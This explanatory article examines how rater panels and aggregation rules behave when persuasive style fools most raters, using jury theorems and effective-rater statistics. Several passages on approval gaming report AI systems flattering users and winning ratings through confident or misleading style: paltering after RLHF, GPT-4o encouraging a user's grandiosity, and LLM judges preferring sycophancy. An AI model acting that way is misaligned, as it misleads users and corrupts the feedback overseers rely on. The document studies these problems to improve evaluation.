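# Panels of independent raters and persuasion that fools most people the same way

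## How human ratings steer AI systems, and what it means to game them

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots use human ratings to train a system and later to measure how good it has become. A rater judges a single answer or compares two answers to the same question. Each judgment is called a label, and the answer or pair of answers being judged is called an item. Developers rely on a large collection of labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question. They often use a language model as the rater because it costs far less than a person, though Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage.

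A label records a rater's approval, and raters can approve of a wrong answer because it sounds right, so a system that learns only from labels will learn to produce both right answers and answers that only sound right. An obvious remedy is to have several people judge each item independently, then average their scores or go with the majority. Whether that helps depends on how raters are fooled, and in particular on whether the same way of writing fools most of them.

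Ratings matter most where no automatic check exists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of labels from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can mark right or wrong. A program can, however, run code or compare a sum with the known result, and developers now train heavily on such tasks. A historical summary or medical advice falls somewhere in between, because it contains facts that a rater could look up but might not.

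### From labels to behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters see pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one, since telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert points out that sometimes both answers are wrong, and the rater's choice then shows only which one looked better.

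The next step turns these choices into scores. Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, *r*, and ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on A's score minus B's. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances.

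Raters cannot score every answer a system will write, so developers train a second model to predict the scores. This reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison in the data, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored that choice one point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty over all comparisons. The trained model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

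The calculation uses only the raters' choices, not their reasons. Suppose a factual mistake lowers an answer's score by one point, because some raters spot it, while a polished and confident manner raises it by one and a half. A polished wrong answer then scores half a point higher than a plain correct one and wins 62% of the comparisons. A reward model that learns to prefer the polished wrong answer has fitted its data correctly.

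Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system over many rounds so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-K selection leaves the system unchanged. The system writes K candidate answers to a question, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A hybrid called rejection sampling trains the system on the winning candidates, and Lambert notes that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more candidates per question. More training or a larger K pushes the answers harder towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Under enough of this optimisation pressure, a slight bias among raters can become a marked habit in the answers.

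Too much pressure ruins a model. It may repeat itself, switch languages halfway through or write nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the score during training:

$$\text{training reward} = r - \lambda \, D_{KL}$$

The term $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the system has drifted from the model it started as. To estimate it, developers take answers that the system now writes, divide each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. An answer that has become ten times as probable enters the average as about 2.3. The number λ sets how heavily drift is penalized. The KL penalty keeps the system near its starting point, but it penalizes a drift towards flattery as much as an equal drift towards accuracy. Lambert reports that many developers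 of reasoning models have dropped the penalty as training runs grew longer and their rewards, which come largely from automatic checks of the answer, became harder to exploit.

### Approval gaming and persuasive style

Approval gaming means getting higher ratings by influencing raters instead of by giving better answers. An AI system can do this without intending to. Training that reinforces whatever scored well will reinforce a soothing tone as readily as a correct date, and the system doesn't have to represent the difference between the two.

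*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a language model before and after RLHF and found that approval rose while candour fell. After training, an evaluator gave more than 80% of the model's answers the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. On one of the study's benchmarks, the training also clearly increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Ordinary users saw a cruder case in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o. When a user told the model that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", it called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged them. Lambert attributes such behaviour partly to labels that give too much weight to a supportive or confident manner and too little to accuracy.

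Raters often respond to persuasive style, meaning features of wording or presentation that raise approval without making an answer more correct. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that raters judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with the user. Length and layout can also raise approval, and they are easy to measure. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a public website run by the French government where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The analysis controlled for which models were competing and for a dozen other features of the text. An increase of one standard deviation in bold type was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8% higher odds. In an otherwise even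 contest, 11% higher odds means winning about 53 votes in a hundred instead of 50.

That is a small edge, and part of it may be deserved. Zilinskas and colleagues note that a longer answer may be more complete. When they adjusted the site's ranking of models for presentation, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the new ranking was a better guide to ability. But *compar:IA* (2026), the platform's own data paper, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

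Accuracy can matter more to users than style. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) studied some 128,000 contests from Arena, a similar site in English, and found that accuracy, as estimated by a language model, was the attribute users valued most. Users varied widely in how much they valued accuracy, tables and long answers. There is nothing wrong with liking tables, but it is a mistake to treat a vote for the answer with the table as evidence that the answer is true.

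Agreement with the user is a less settled example than the others. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), human annotators showed no preference for the more sycophantic of two answers, choosing it about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. People who rate an answer to someone else's question may have little reason to enjoy its flattery. For sycophancy, at least, replacing human raters with models would make approval easier to game.

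A good answer should persuade, and a rater convinced by a sound argument has done the job properly. Persuasion becomes a problem when it works just as well for a wrong answer. One way to test this is to replace the central fact in a persuasive answer with a false one, leave everything else alone, and see whether approval falls. A calculation that the rater can follow line by line stops being convincing once a line is wrong, but bold type and a brisk tone work as well as before. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes this condition in its definitions of biases in language-model judges, and the definitions fit people too. A judge with authority bias prefers answers with citations whether or not they are correct, and a judge with beauty bias prefers pleasing formatting even when the content is incorrect.

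Whether a sentence is honest persuasion or persuasive style can depend on which panel member reads it. A citation, for example, gives a reason to a rater who opens the source and reads it, but it is only style to a rater who just notices that it is there.

### Seven raters and one mistake

A panel is a group of raters who judge the same item without consulting one another. An aggregation rule combines their labels into one result, usually the mean when raters give scores and the majority vote when they choose between two answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100 and the mean became the reference score. In a test of screen designs, *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) had three people compare each pair and took the majority vote.

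A panel of nine raters is large by current standards. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the study behind their article, traces the common choice of three to five to a 2008 machine learning paper that did not deal with evaluation. Fradkin and colleagues note that every question on Arena receives a single vote.

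For each of the roughly 40,000 items in their training data, Wang and colleagues had three to five raters mark their preference on a scale from −3 to 3. The team averaged the three labels that lay closest together and discarded any others as outliers. If even those three lay more than two points apart, it dropped the item. This rule guards against careless raters, but it can also discard the judgments of careful ones. If three of five raters fall for a slick answer and two catch the error in it, the rule is likely to discard the two correct labels.

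Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened and why it mattered. Answer A is fluent, well organised and confidently worded, but it gives the year as 1859, when digging began. Answer B is shorter and flatter, but it gives the correct year, 1869. Of seven raters who compare the two, six find nothing wrong with A and prefer it. The seventh knows the date and chooses B.

A wins the majority vote six to one. If the raters had instead scored A alone from 0 to 10, they might have given it 9, 8, 8, 7, 9, 8 and, from the rater who knew the date, 3. The mean would be 7.4, compared with 8.2 without that rater. The objection would therefore lower the mean slightly, but it doesn't change the result of the majority vote. One rater picked at random from the seven would have had a one-in-seven chance of catching the mistake, while a majority vote of the same seven had no chance.

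If five of the raters had known the date, the comparison would have come out the other way, and the vote would have caught an error that a single rater could easily have missed. A developer who sets up a panel doesn't know in advance whether most of its raters will catch an error, and the writer of a persuasive answer, human or machine, can influence that to some extent. Asking seven people instead of one therefore may not make the error more likely to be caught.

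## When a majority of raters is more reliable than one rater

Whether seven raters do better than one depends first of all on how often each of them is right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out the connection in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes between two options, exactly one of which is correct, and it has two premises. Each member picks the correct option with the same probability *p*, which is greater than 1/2. The members also err independently, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. If both premises hold, a majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy climbs towards certainty as the group grows. (The group should have an odd number of members, to rule out ties.)

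A panel of three shows why. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers with probability 0.6. One rater gives a label, and then two more raters join. The newcomers change the result only if both of them disagree with the first rater. They rescue a wrong label in 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 14.4% of cases and overturn a right one in 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6%. The difference, 4.8 percentage points, lifts accuracy from 0.600 to 0.648. Every later pair helps in the same way but by less, because it matters only when a single vote separates the two sides. For any odd number *n* of raters, the chance that the majority is right is

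$$M_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the raters are correct.

| Raters | Majority is right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority is right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 7 | 0.710 | 0.290 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.154 |

The last column mirrors the one before it. When raters are wrong more often than right, each extra pair of raters makes the majority less likely to be right, and a very large panel is almost certain to be wrong. If most people in the pool don't know when the Suez Canal opened and prefer a confident wrong answer, hiring more of them makes the majority more likely to choose that answer.

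The premise that everyone has the same *p* matters too. If an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker raters sometimes outvote the expert. This happens even though all three are right more than half the time. The theorem also assumes that a correct option exists before anyone votes. It applies to a date or a calculation, but much less clearly to which of two stories is more engaging.

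With enough voters, the theorem gives implausible results. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time would reach a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987. No electorate is that reliable, so at least one of the theorem's premises must fail in practice. Dietrich and Spiekermann mainly blame the independence premise.

### Three things called independence

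Raters on a panel don't necessarily err independently just because they don't consult one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls assuming that they do a tempting mistake. "Independence" covers several conditions, so it helps to name each one separately.

Separation means that no rater's label influences another's. Raters in separate rooms have it.

Condorcet's theorem requires raters to be independent given the truth. This means that if an observer already knows which answer is better, seeing six raters' labels doesn't help the observer predict a seventh rater's label.

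Independence given everything shared is a weaker requirement. Suppose an observer knows which answer is better and everything that could have swayed several raters at once, such as the wording of the answers, the labelling instructions and the raters' prior beliefs. The requirement is met if seeing the six labels would not help that observer predict another rater's label.

Keeping raters apart does not guarantee that their judgments are independent given the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating with each other. The economists have all read the same bank balance sheets, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they interpret the figures with the same theories. Even bad weather could link their errors, if it gives all of them headaches.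 When one economist wrongly forecasts growth, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others are probably wrong too.

Putting raters in separate rooms stops them from influencing one another, but their errors can still be correlated because of what they share. According to a principle due to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, events that don't influence one another are independent once all their common causes are held fixed. Holding only the text of the answers fixed can leave the raters' errors correlated, because two raters who went to similar schools may share a misconception that appears nowhere on the screen.

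The second difficulty is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Holding more of the circumstances fixed makes it more plausible that the remaining errors are independent, but less plausible that raters are right more than half the time in every set of circumstances. For example, raters may do well across all items but badly on confidently worded answers that contain a wrong date. So although each of Condorcet's two premises is reasonable under some description of the task, they are seldom both reasonable under the same description.

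### Jurors who share their evidence

In one important case, we can calculate exactly how much a panel loses when its members share their evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) begins with two kinds of jury. In the first, each juror inspects the crime scene from a different angle, so every new juror brings new evidence. In the second, all jurors hear the same witnesses in court. Condorcet's theorem may suit the first kind, but Dietrich and List argue that nearly all real juries, and many expert panels, are of the second. A rating panel usually is too, since its members all read the same two answers.

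In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence. They imagine an ideal observer who doesn't know the truth but interprets the available evidence as well as anyone could. Each real juror has a probability above 1/2 of agreeing with this observer, and once the evidence is fixed, the jurors depart from the observer's interpretation independently of one another. Jurors can still disagree about the same evidence, as in their 2002 draft, where one juror takes a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another as a sign of guilt.

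Even the ideal observer can be wrong, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Let *q* be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. If each juror matches the ideal reading with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{majority is right}) = q\,M_n(p) + (1-q)\,\bigl(1 - M_n(p)\bigr)$$

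The first term covers sound evidence that the majority reads correctly. The second covers misleading evidence that the majority misreads, and so is right by luck. As the jury grows, $M_n(p)$ approaches 1, the lucky cases disappear, and the whole expression tends to *q*, so the majority of a very large jury is right about as often as its evidence is sound.

Dietrich and List give a simple case in which votes are not independent given the truth. If you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty", you would expect the eleventh to do the same, because ten wrong votes suggest that the evidence is badly misleading. Under Condorcet's premises, the first ten votes would not change your prediction of the eleventh.

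Unanimity is also much weaker evidence. Suppose guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and the evidence points the right way 90% of the time. Nobody should then be more than 90% confident of guilt, even if every juror votes "guilty". A court that requires 95% confidence could never convict, and Dietrich and List note that a jury of ten million would make no difference. In Condorcet's model, by contrast, three unanimous jurors who are each right 75% of the time would justify 96% confidence.

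Persuasive style doesn't quite fit this account. An ideal reader would give a confident tone no weight, so it isn't misleading evidence in Dietrich and List's sense. But it draws ordinary readers away from the ideal reading, perhaps most of them at once. Dietrich and List rule this out by assuming that every juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal reader would, whatever the evidence is.

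Dietrich and Spiekermann drop that assumption. They define a problem as the truth together with all the common causes of the votes, and ask how often a voter is right on each problem. A problem is easy if a voter is right more than half the time and difficult if a voter is right less than half the time. The majority of a large group will get a difficult problem wrong, whatever makes it difficult. The accuracy of a very large group is therefore the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which voters are right exactly half the time.

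A majority can be less reliable than a single voter. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, half the problems are easy, and each voter is right on them 99% of the time. The other half are difficult, and each voter is right on them 49% of the time. A single voter is therefore right on 74% of all problems. A very large group is right on only about 50%, because its majority is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the difficult ones.

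Dietrich and Spiekermann also found a condition under which larger groups keep improving. Problems on which voters are right 70% of the time must be at least as common as problems on which they are right 30% of the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of rates above and below 50% that add up to 100%. Even then, the group doesn't become infallible. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on 80% of problems, and more likely to be wrong on the other 20%, the group's accuracy approaches 80% as it grows.

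### A thousand items, two hundred of them persuasive

The same proportions can describe a rating panel. Suppose a developer wants labels for 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one better answer. In 800 pairs, a rater picks the better answer with probability 0.75. In the other 200, the worse answer is more persuasive, and a rater picks the better answer with probability 0.30. Raters err independently within each group. A single rater's accuracy over all pairs is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.66. Applying the formula for $M_n(p)$ to each group and weighting the results the same way gives the accuracy of a majority of $n$ raters.

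| Raters | Accuracy on ordinary items | Accuracy on persuasive items | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Very large panel | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

The panel of seven makes about a third fewer errors than one rater, but it makes more errors on persuasive items. A developer who looks only at the totals in the last column will see the improvement and miss this increase. One rater would make about 340 errors, 200 of them on ordinary items and 140 on persuasive ones. Seven raters make about 56 on ordinary items and 175 on persuasive ones, so three quarters of their errors favour a persuasive wrong answer, and with a very large panel all of them do.

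The raters in this example never speak to each other, but their errors are still correlated. A rater picked at random is wrong on 34% of items. If one rater gets an item wrong, the chance that the next rater also gets it wrong is 44%. After five wrong labels in a row, that chance is 69%, because the item is almost certainly a persuasive one. A panel with correlated errors is worth fewer raters than it contains, which is the idea behind the effective number of raters.

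Accuracy over all items peaks at about 0.801 with 29 raters and then falls back towards 0.800. The example breaks Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition because raters are right 30% of the time on the persuasive fifth of the items, and there are no items on which they are right 70% of the time to offset this. The decline is too small to matter here, but it becomes substantial if accuracy on the persuasive items is closer to 0.5. If it is 0.45 instead of 0.30, a panel of 25 reaches 0.86 overall, while a very large panel still ends up at 0.80. The smaller panel does better because its majority is sometimes right about a persuasive item by chance.

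The share of persuasive items deserves more attention than the size of the panel. With the original accuracies of 0.75 on ordinary items and 0.30 on persuasive ones, a single rater would outperform a very large panel if more than about 45% of the items were persuasive. The example assumes 20%, but a system that learns what raters like can raise that share.

The reliability of a majority also depends on how close raters' accuracy on the persuasive items is to one half. Better training or clearer instructions might raise that accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45. That would help a single rater and a panel of seven, but a very large panel would still get every persuasive item wrong. If accuracy rose further to 0.55, a very large panel would get them all right.

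### Raters who check and raters who go by the common cue

The figure of 0.30 does not explain what raters are doing when they go wrong, but a model from biology offers one mechanism. In *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, Kao and Couzin (2014) model groups of animals that choose by majority between two options, such as two places to feed. Each animal follows one of two cues. One cue gives each animal an independent observation. The other gives them all the same observation, as a loud noise or a large landmark might, so all the animals that follow it are right or wrong together.

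For a rating panel, the independent cue is a rater's own check, such as working through the calculation or looking up the date. The common cue is the impression that an answer makes on everybody. Let *c* be the share of raters who check, *r* the probability that a check gives the right result, and *h* the probability that the common cue points to the better answer. When the common cue is right, a rater is correct with probability $cr + (1-c)$. When it is wrong, a rater is correct only by checking successfully, which has probability $cr$.

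A very large panel can get both kinds of item right only if *cr* is greater than 1/2, which means

$$c > \frac{1}{2r}$$

At least 56% of raters must check if checks succeed 90% of the time, 67% if they succeed 75% of the time, and 83% if they succeed 60% of the time. Below the threshold, the accuracy of a very large panel falls to *h*, the reliability of the common cue. This can happen even when most raters check. If 60% check and their checks succeed 75% of the time, only 45% of the panel is certain to answer correctly, so the common cue decides the majority's answer on every item.

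Below the threshold, adding raters beyond a certain panel size makes the majority less accurate. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* (Kao and Couzin, 2019) uses a case in which 60% of individuals follow their own cue, which is right 65% of the time, and the rest follow a common cue that is right half the time. The threshold in this case is 77% of individuals following their own cue. The majority's calculated accuracy is 59% for one individual, peaks at 61.7% for a group of five, then falls to about 53% for a group of 51 and 50% in the limit. A small group sometimes happens to include enough individuals whose own cues are correct to outvote a misleading common cue, but this becomes less likely as the group grows and the proportions get closer to their expected values.

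The example of the thousand items fits this model exactly. If the common cue were reliable on 80% of items, 55% of raters did their own check, and those checks succeeded about 55% of the time, raters would be right 75% of the time on ordinary items and 30% on persuasive ones. At that success rate, 92% of raters would have to do their own check before the majority of a very large panel could be right when the common cue is misleading.

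The model fits rating in several ways. Raters often choose between checking an answer and trusting their impression of it, and they all form that impression from the same words on the same screen. The model also applies equally well whether every rater checks 60% of the items or 60% of raters check every item, as long as the developer draws a new random panel for each item.

The common cue fits less well. Kao and Couzin assume that it is right at least half the time, which is reasonable for a landmark or a smell because neither is designed to persuade. But training can push a system towards whatever wording wins approval, and on difficult questions a confident manner might accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. In that case *h* falls below 1/2, and a very large panel under the threshold does worse than a coin toss. The assumption that everyone who follows the common cue gets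 the same signal is also too simple, because some readers dislike the style that persuades others.

Checks are not always independent either. If ten raters look up a date on the same web page and the page is wrong, it becomes another common cue that misleads them all. A developer who counts all ten as checkers might wrongly conclude that the panel is safely above the threshold.

Animals can also learn which cue to trust by seeing how their decisions turn out. Kao, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups*, simulated groups whose members all experienced the result of each decision, such as finding food or finding none. Over many decisions, the members came to give the independent cue extra weight, and the groups came close to the best possible accuracy, although no individual could tell which cue was shared. Raters mostly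 can't learn this way, because those who judge open questions rarely find out which answer was right. A project that rewards raters for agreeing with their colleagues teaches them to follow the shared cue.

Without such learning, the threshold is hard to reach. Kao and Couzin (2014) calculated that, across all possible reliabilities of the two cues, groups would reach it in 18% of cases if individuals relied on each cue in proportion to its reliability. Groups would never reach it if individuals chose between the cues at random, because more than half the group must use even a perfect check.

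Under this model, a developer gains far more by getting more raters to check than by looking for the ideal panel size. In the 2019 example, the best group beats a single individual by less than three percentage points, and finding its size requires knowing *c*, *r* and *h*, which a developer doesn't know. If 80% of individuals in that example, rather than 60%, used their own cue, the group would cross the threshold, and its accuracy would climb towards 1 as it grew.

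The model also implies that votes are more evenly split when the common cue misleads, which a developer could use to decide which items to set aside. This happens because checks, as long as they succeed more often than they fail, add to the majority when the cue is right and cut into it when the cue is wrong. Winklmayr, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *The wisdom of stalemates*, simulated groups whose members could influence their neighbours and sometimes failed to agree. The deadlocks came mostly when the common cue was wrong, so the decisions groups did reach were more accurate than a simple majority vote. Those results count only the decided cases and assign no penalty to a deadlock, whereas a developer who sets an item aside has paid for labels and got no result.

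A panel can get part of this benefit without discussion by accepting a result only when the vote is lopsided. Suppose the developer of the thousand items keeps a result only if at least six of the seven raters agree. That leaves about 42% of the items, and accuracy on them is 0.84, compared with 0.77 when any majority is enough. But about a third of the persuasive wrong answers still get at least six votes, as the wrong date for the Suez Canal did.

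## Shared error, correlated error and the effective number of raters

To work out how many independent raters a panel with correlated errors is worth, it helps to split each rating into three parts. If rater *j* gives item *i* the rating $x_{ij}$, then

$$x_{ij} = q_i + s_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the true quality of the answer. The shared error $s_i$ is the average error that the whole pool of possible raters would make on the item. The rater-specific error $e_{ij}$ is the rest of rater $j$'s error, and it averages to zero across the pool.

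The answer that misdated the Suez Canal got the scores 9, 8, 8, 7, 9, 8 and 3. Suppose the whole pool of raters would also give it an average of about 7.4, and that an answer with the wrong year deserves a 4. The shared error is then +3.4. The rater who knew the date and gave a 3 was only one point off, but has a specific error of −4.4 because specific error is measured from the pool's average. Adding raters brings the panel's mean closer to 7.4, so it doesn't remove the shared error.

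A developer can't determine the size of the shared error from the ratings alone, because quality and shared error appear in them only as a sum. An answer worth 4 with a shared error of 3.4 gets the same scores as an answer worth 7.4 with no shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for panels of any size. Separating quality from shared error requires an external check or an extra assumption about the raters.

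### How many independent raters a panel is worth

The mean of *n* ratings contains the item's quality, the whole of the shared error, and the average of *n* rater-specific errors. Suppose the shared error varies around zero from item to item with variance $\sigma_s^2$ (the average squared distance from the mean), and the rater-specific errors are independent with variance $\sigma_e^2$. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*, so the variance of the panel's error is

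$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

A single rater's error has variance $\sigma^2 = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Let ρ be the fraction of it that comes from shared error, $\sigma_s^2/\sigma^2$. This fraction is also the correlation between two raters' errors, because the shared part is all that their errors have in common. The variance of the panel's error then becomes

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

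A panel of *m* fully independent raters would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The effective number of raters is the value of *m* that makes the two variances equal:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

As *n* grows, the effective number of raters approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. The statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction in 1965 for surveys that interview people in clusters. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that dependent sources give as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

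| Raters on the panel | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

A correlation of 0.1 between raters' errors reduces the effective number of raters by 0.5 in a panel of three and by about 90 in a panel of a hundred. At a correlation of 0.4, expanding a panel from nine raters to a hundred adds the equivalent of about a third of one independent rater.

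The formula also works for right-or-wrong labels if each wrong label counts as 1 and each right one as 0. In the thousand-item example, a rater is wrong on 34% of items, and two raters are both wrong on 14.8%, compared with 11.6% if their errors were independent. The correlation is therefore 0.14, which makes the panel of seven worth 3.8 independent raters. No panel from that pool is worth more than 6.9.

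### A constant tilt and errors that vary by item

The derivation assumes that shared errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and average zero. Persuasive style can instead push ratings in the same direction every time. For answers written in such a style, the shared error has a constant part, *b*, which is the pool's tilt towards the style, and a part that varies from item to item. The effective number of raters covers only the varying part. The average squared error of the panel's mean is

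$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of a rater's error around the tilt. Suppose raters add one point on average to confidently worded answers, and the rest of each rater's error has a standard deviation of two points. With independent errors, the average squared error is 5 for one rater, 1.44 for nine and 1.04 for a hundred. Nearly all of what remains is the tilt. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred raters still leave 1.83, of which the tilt contributes 1 and the varying errors 0.83.

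*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes one such case, in which raters under sustained stress may come to favour answers that immediately validate the user's feelings. If stressed raters produce a fraction *f* of the labels, and stress raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, that probability rises by *f*δ across all labels. For example, if a fifth of labels come from stressed raters and stress adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favour of the validating answer. A reward model that fits these labels exactly scores the validating answer 0.12 points higher.

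The correlation between raters doesn't affect *f*δ, but it does affect how precisely a developer can estimate anything from the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, such as the staff of five contractors, with one label from each rater. If errors within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, each cluster gives as much precision as 9.6 independent raters, and the whole workforce as much as about 48. If the correlation is 0.2, the workforce gives as much as about 25. The three-point shift is the same in both cases and with 1,000 independent raters.

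Most of the loss in this illustration comes from the size of the clusters. At a correlation of 0.1, each cluster is worth at most ten independent raters, so the five contractors could never supply more than 50, however many people they hired. The same 1,000 people in a hundred clusters of ten would be worth about 526. Both figures assume that clusters err independently, which is plausible for errors caused by stress from one contractor's working conditions. A writing style that sways readers everywhere would correlate errors across clusters and lower the effective number of raters further.

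The values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who label preferences for RLHF, and they present the effect of stress as a hypothesis to test. They cite clustered surveys, where answers about attitudes and sensitive topics can be substantially correlated, as a reason to expect similar correlation among raters.

A tilt and a varying shared error call for different remedies. A developer who has measured a tilt against an external check can subtract it, and it cancels when two answers being compared use the persuasive style equally. A varying error is harder to remove from a single item because the developer doesn't know its direction. But when a developer compares two AI systems over thousands of items, varying errors tend to cancel, at least until a system learns to produce the answers that benefit from them. A tilt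 continues to favor the system that uses the persuasive style more often.

### Nine judges worth about two

Most measurements of the effective number come from language models acting as raters, because having many of them label the same items is cheap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

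Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine together were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 on average, so adding the other four contributed only 0.22. At this correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Kohli simulated each judge's labels at random from that judge's own pattern of mistakes, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. The prediction therefore allows for some items being harder for people than others, but a sentence pair that people find clear still counts as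 easy even if it misleads most models.

The judges were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items they agreed on unanimously, and the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the 681 items that split the panel. Unanimity was a useful sign because it cut the risk of error to about a quarter, but independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of the items they agreed on unanimously. A developer who checked only the split items would have missed about 29 of the panel's 280 errors.

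Changing the wording of the instructions, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' output barely changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli also ran a test closer to the rating of chatbots, using 1,000 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench, where each pair has a fixed correct choice. The effective number for the nine judges was 1.99 on this test. The majority chose correctly on 92.7% of pairs, while the best single judge was correct on 95.5% and independent judges would have reached 99.5%. To use the best judge instead, a developer would need some correct labels to identify it.

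A much larger panel did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on the same kind of sentence pairs and on two related tasks. By Kohli's measure, the panels were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 judges. The number depends on what the panel is used for, however. In reproducing the full spread of human labels, including minority views, the 32 models matched between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

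Li and colleagues also found that a fixed preference for some labels over others accounted for 11.3%, 4.8% and 0.1% of the panel's squared error on the three tasks. The rest varied from item to item. Sentence pairs leave little room for flattery or bold type, so fixed biases may not be as small when judges read long chatbot answers.

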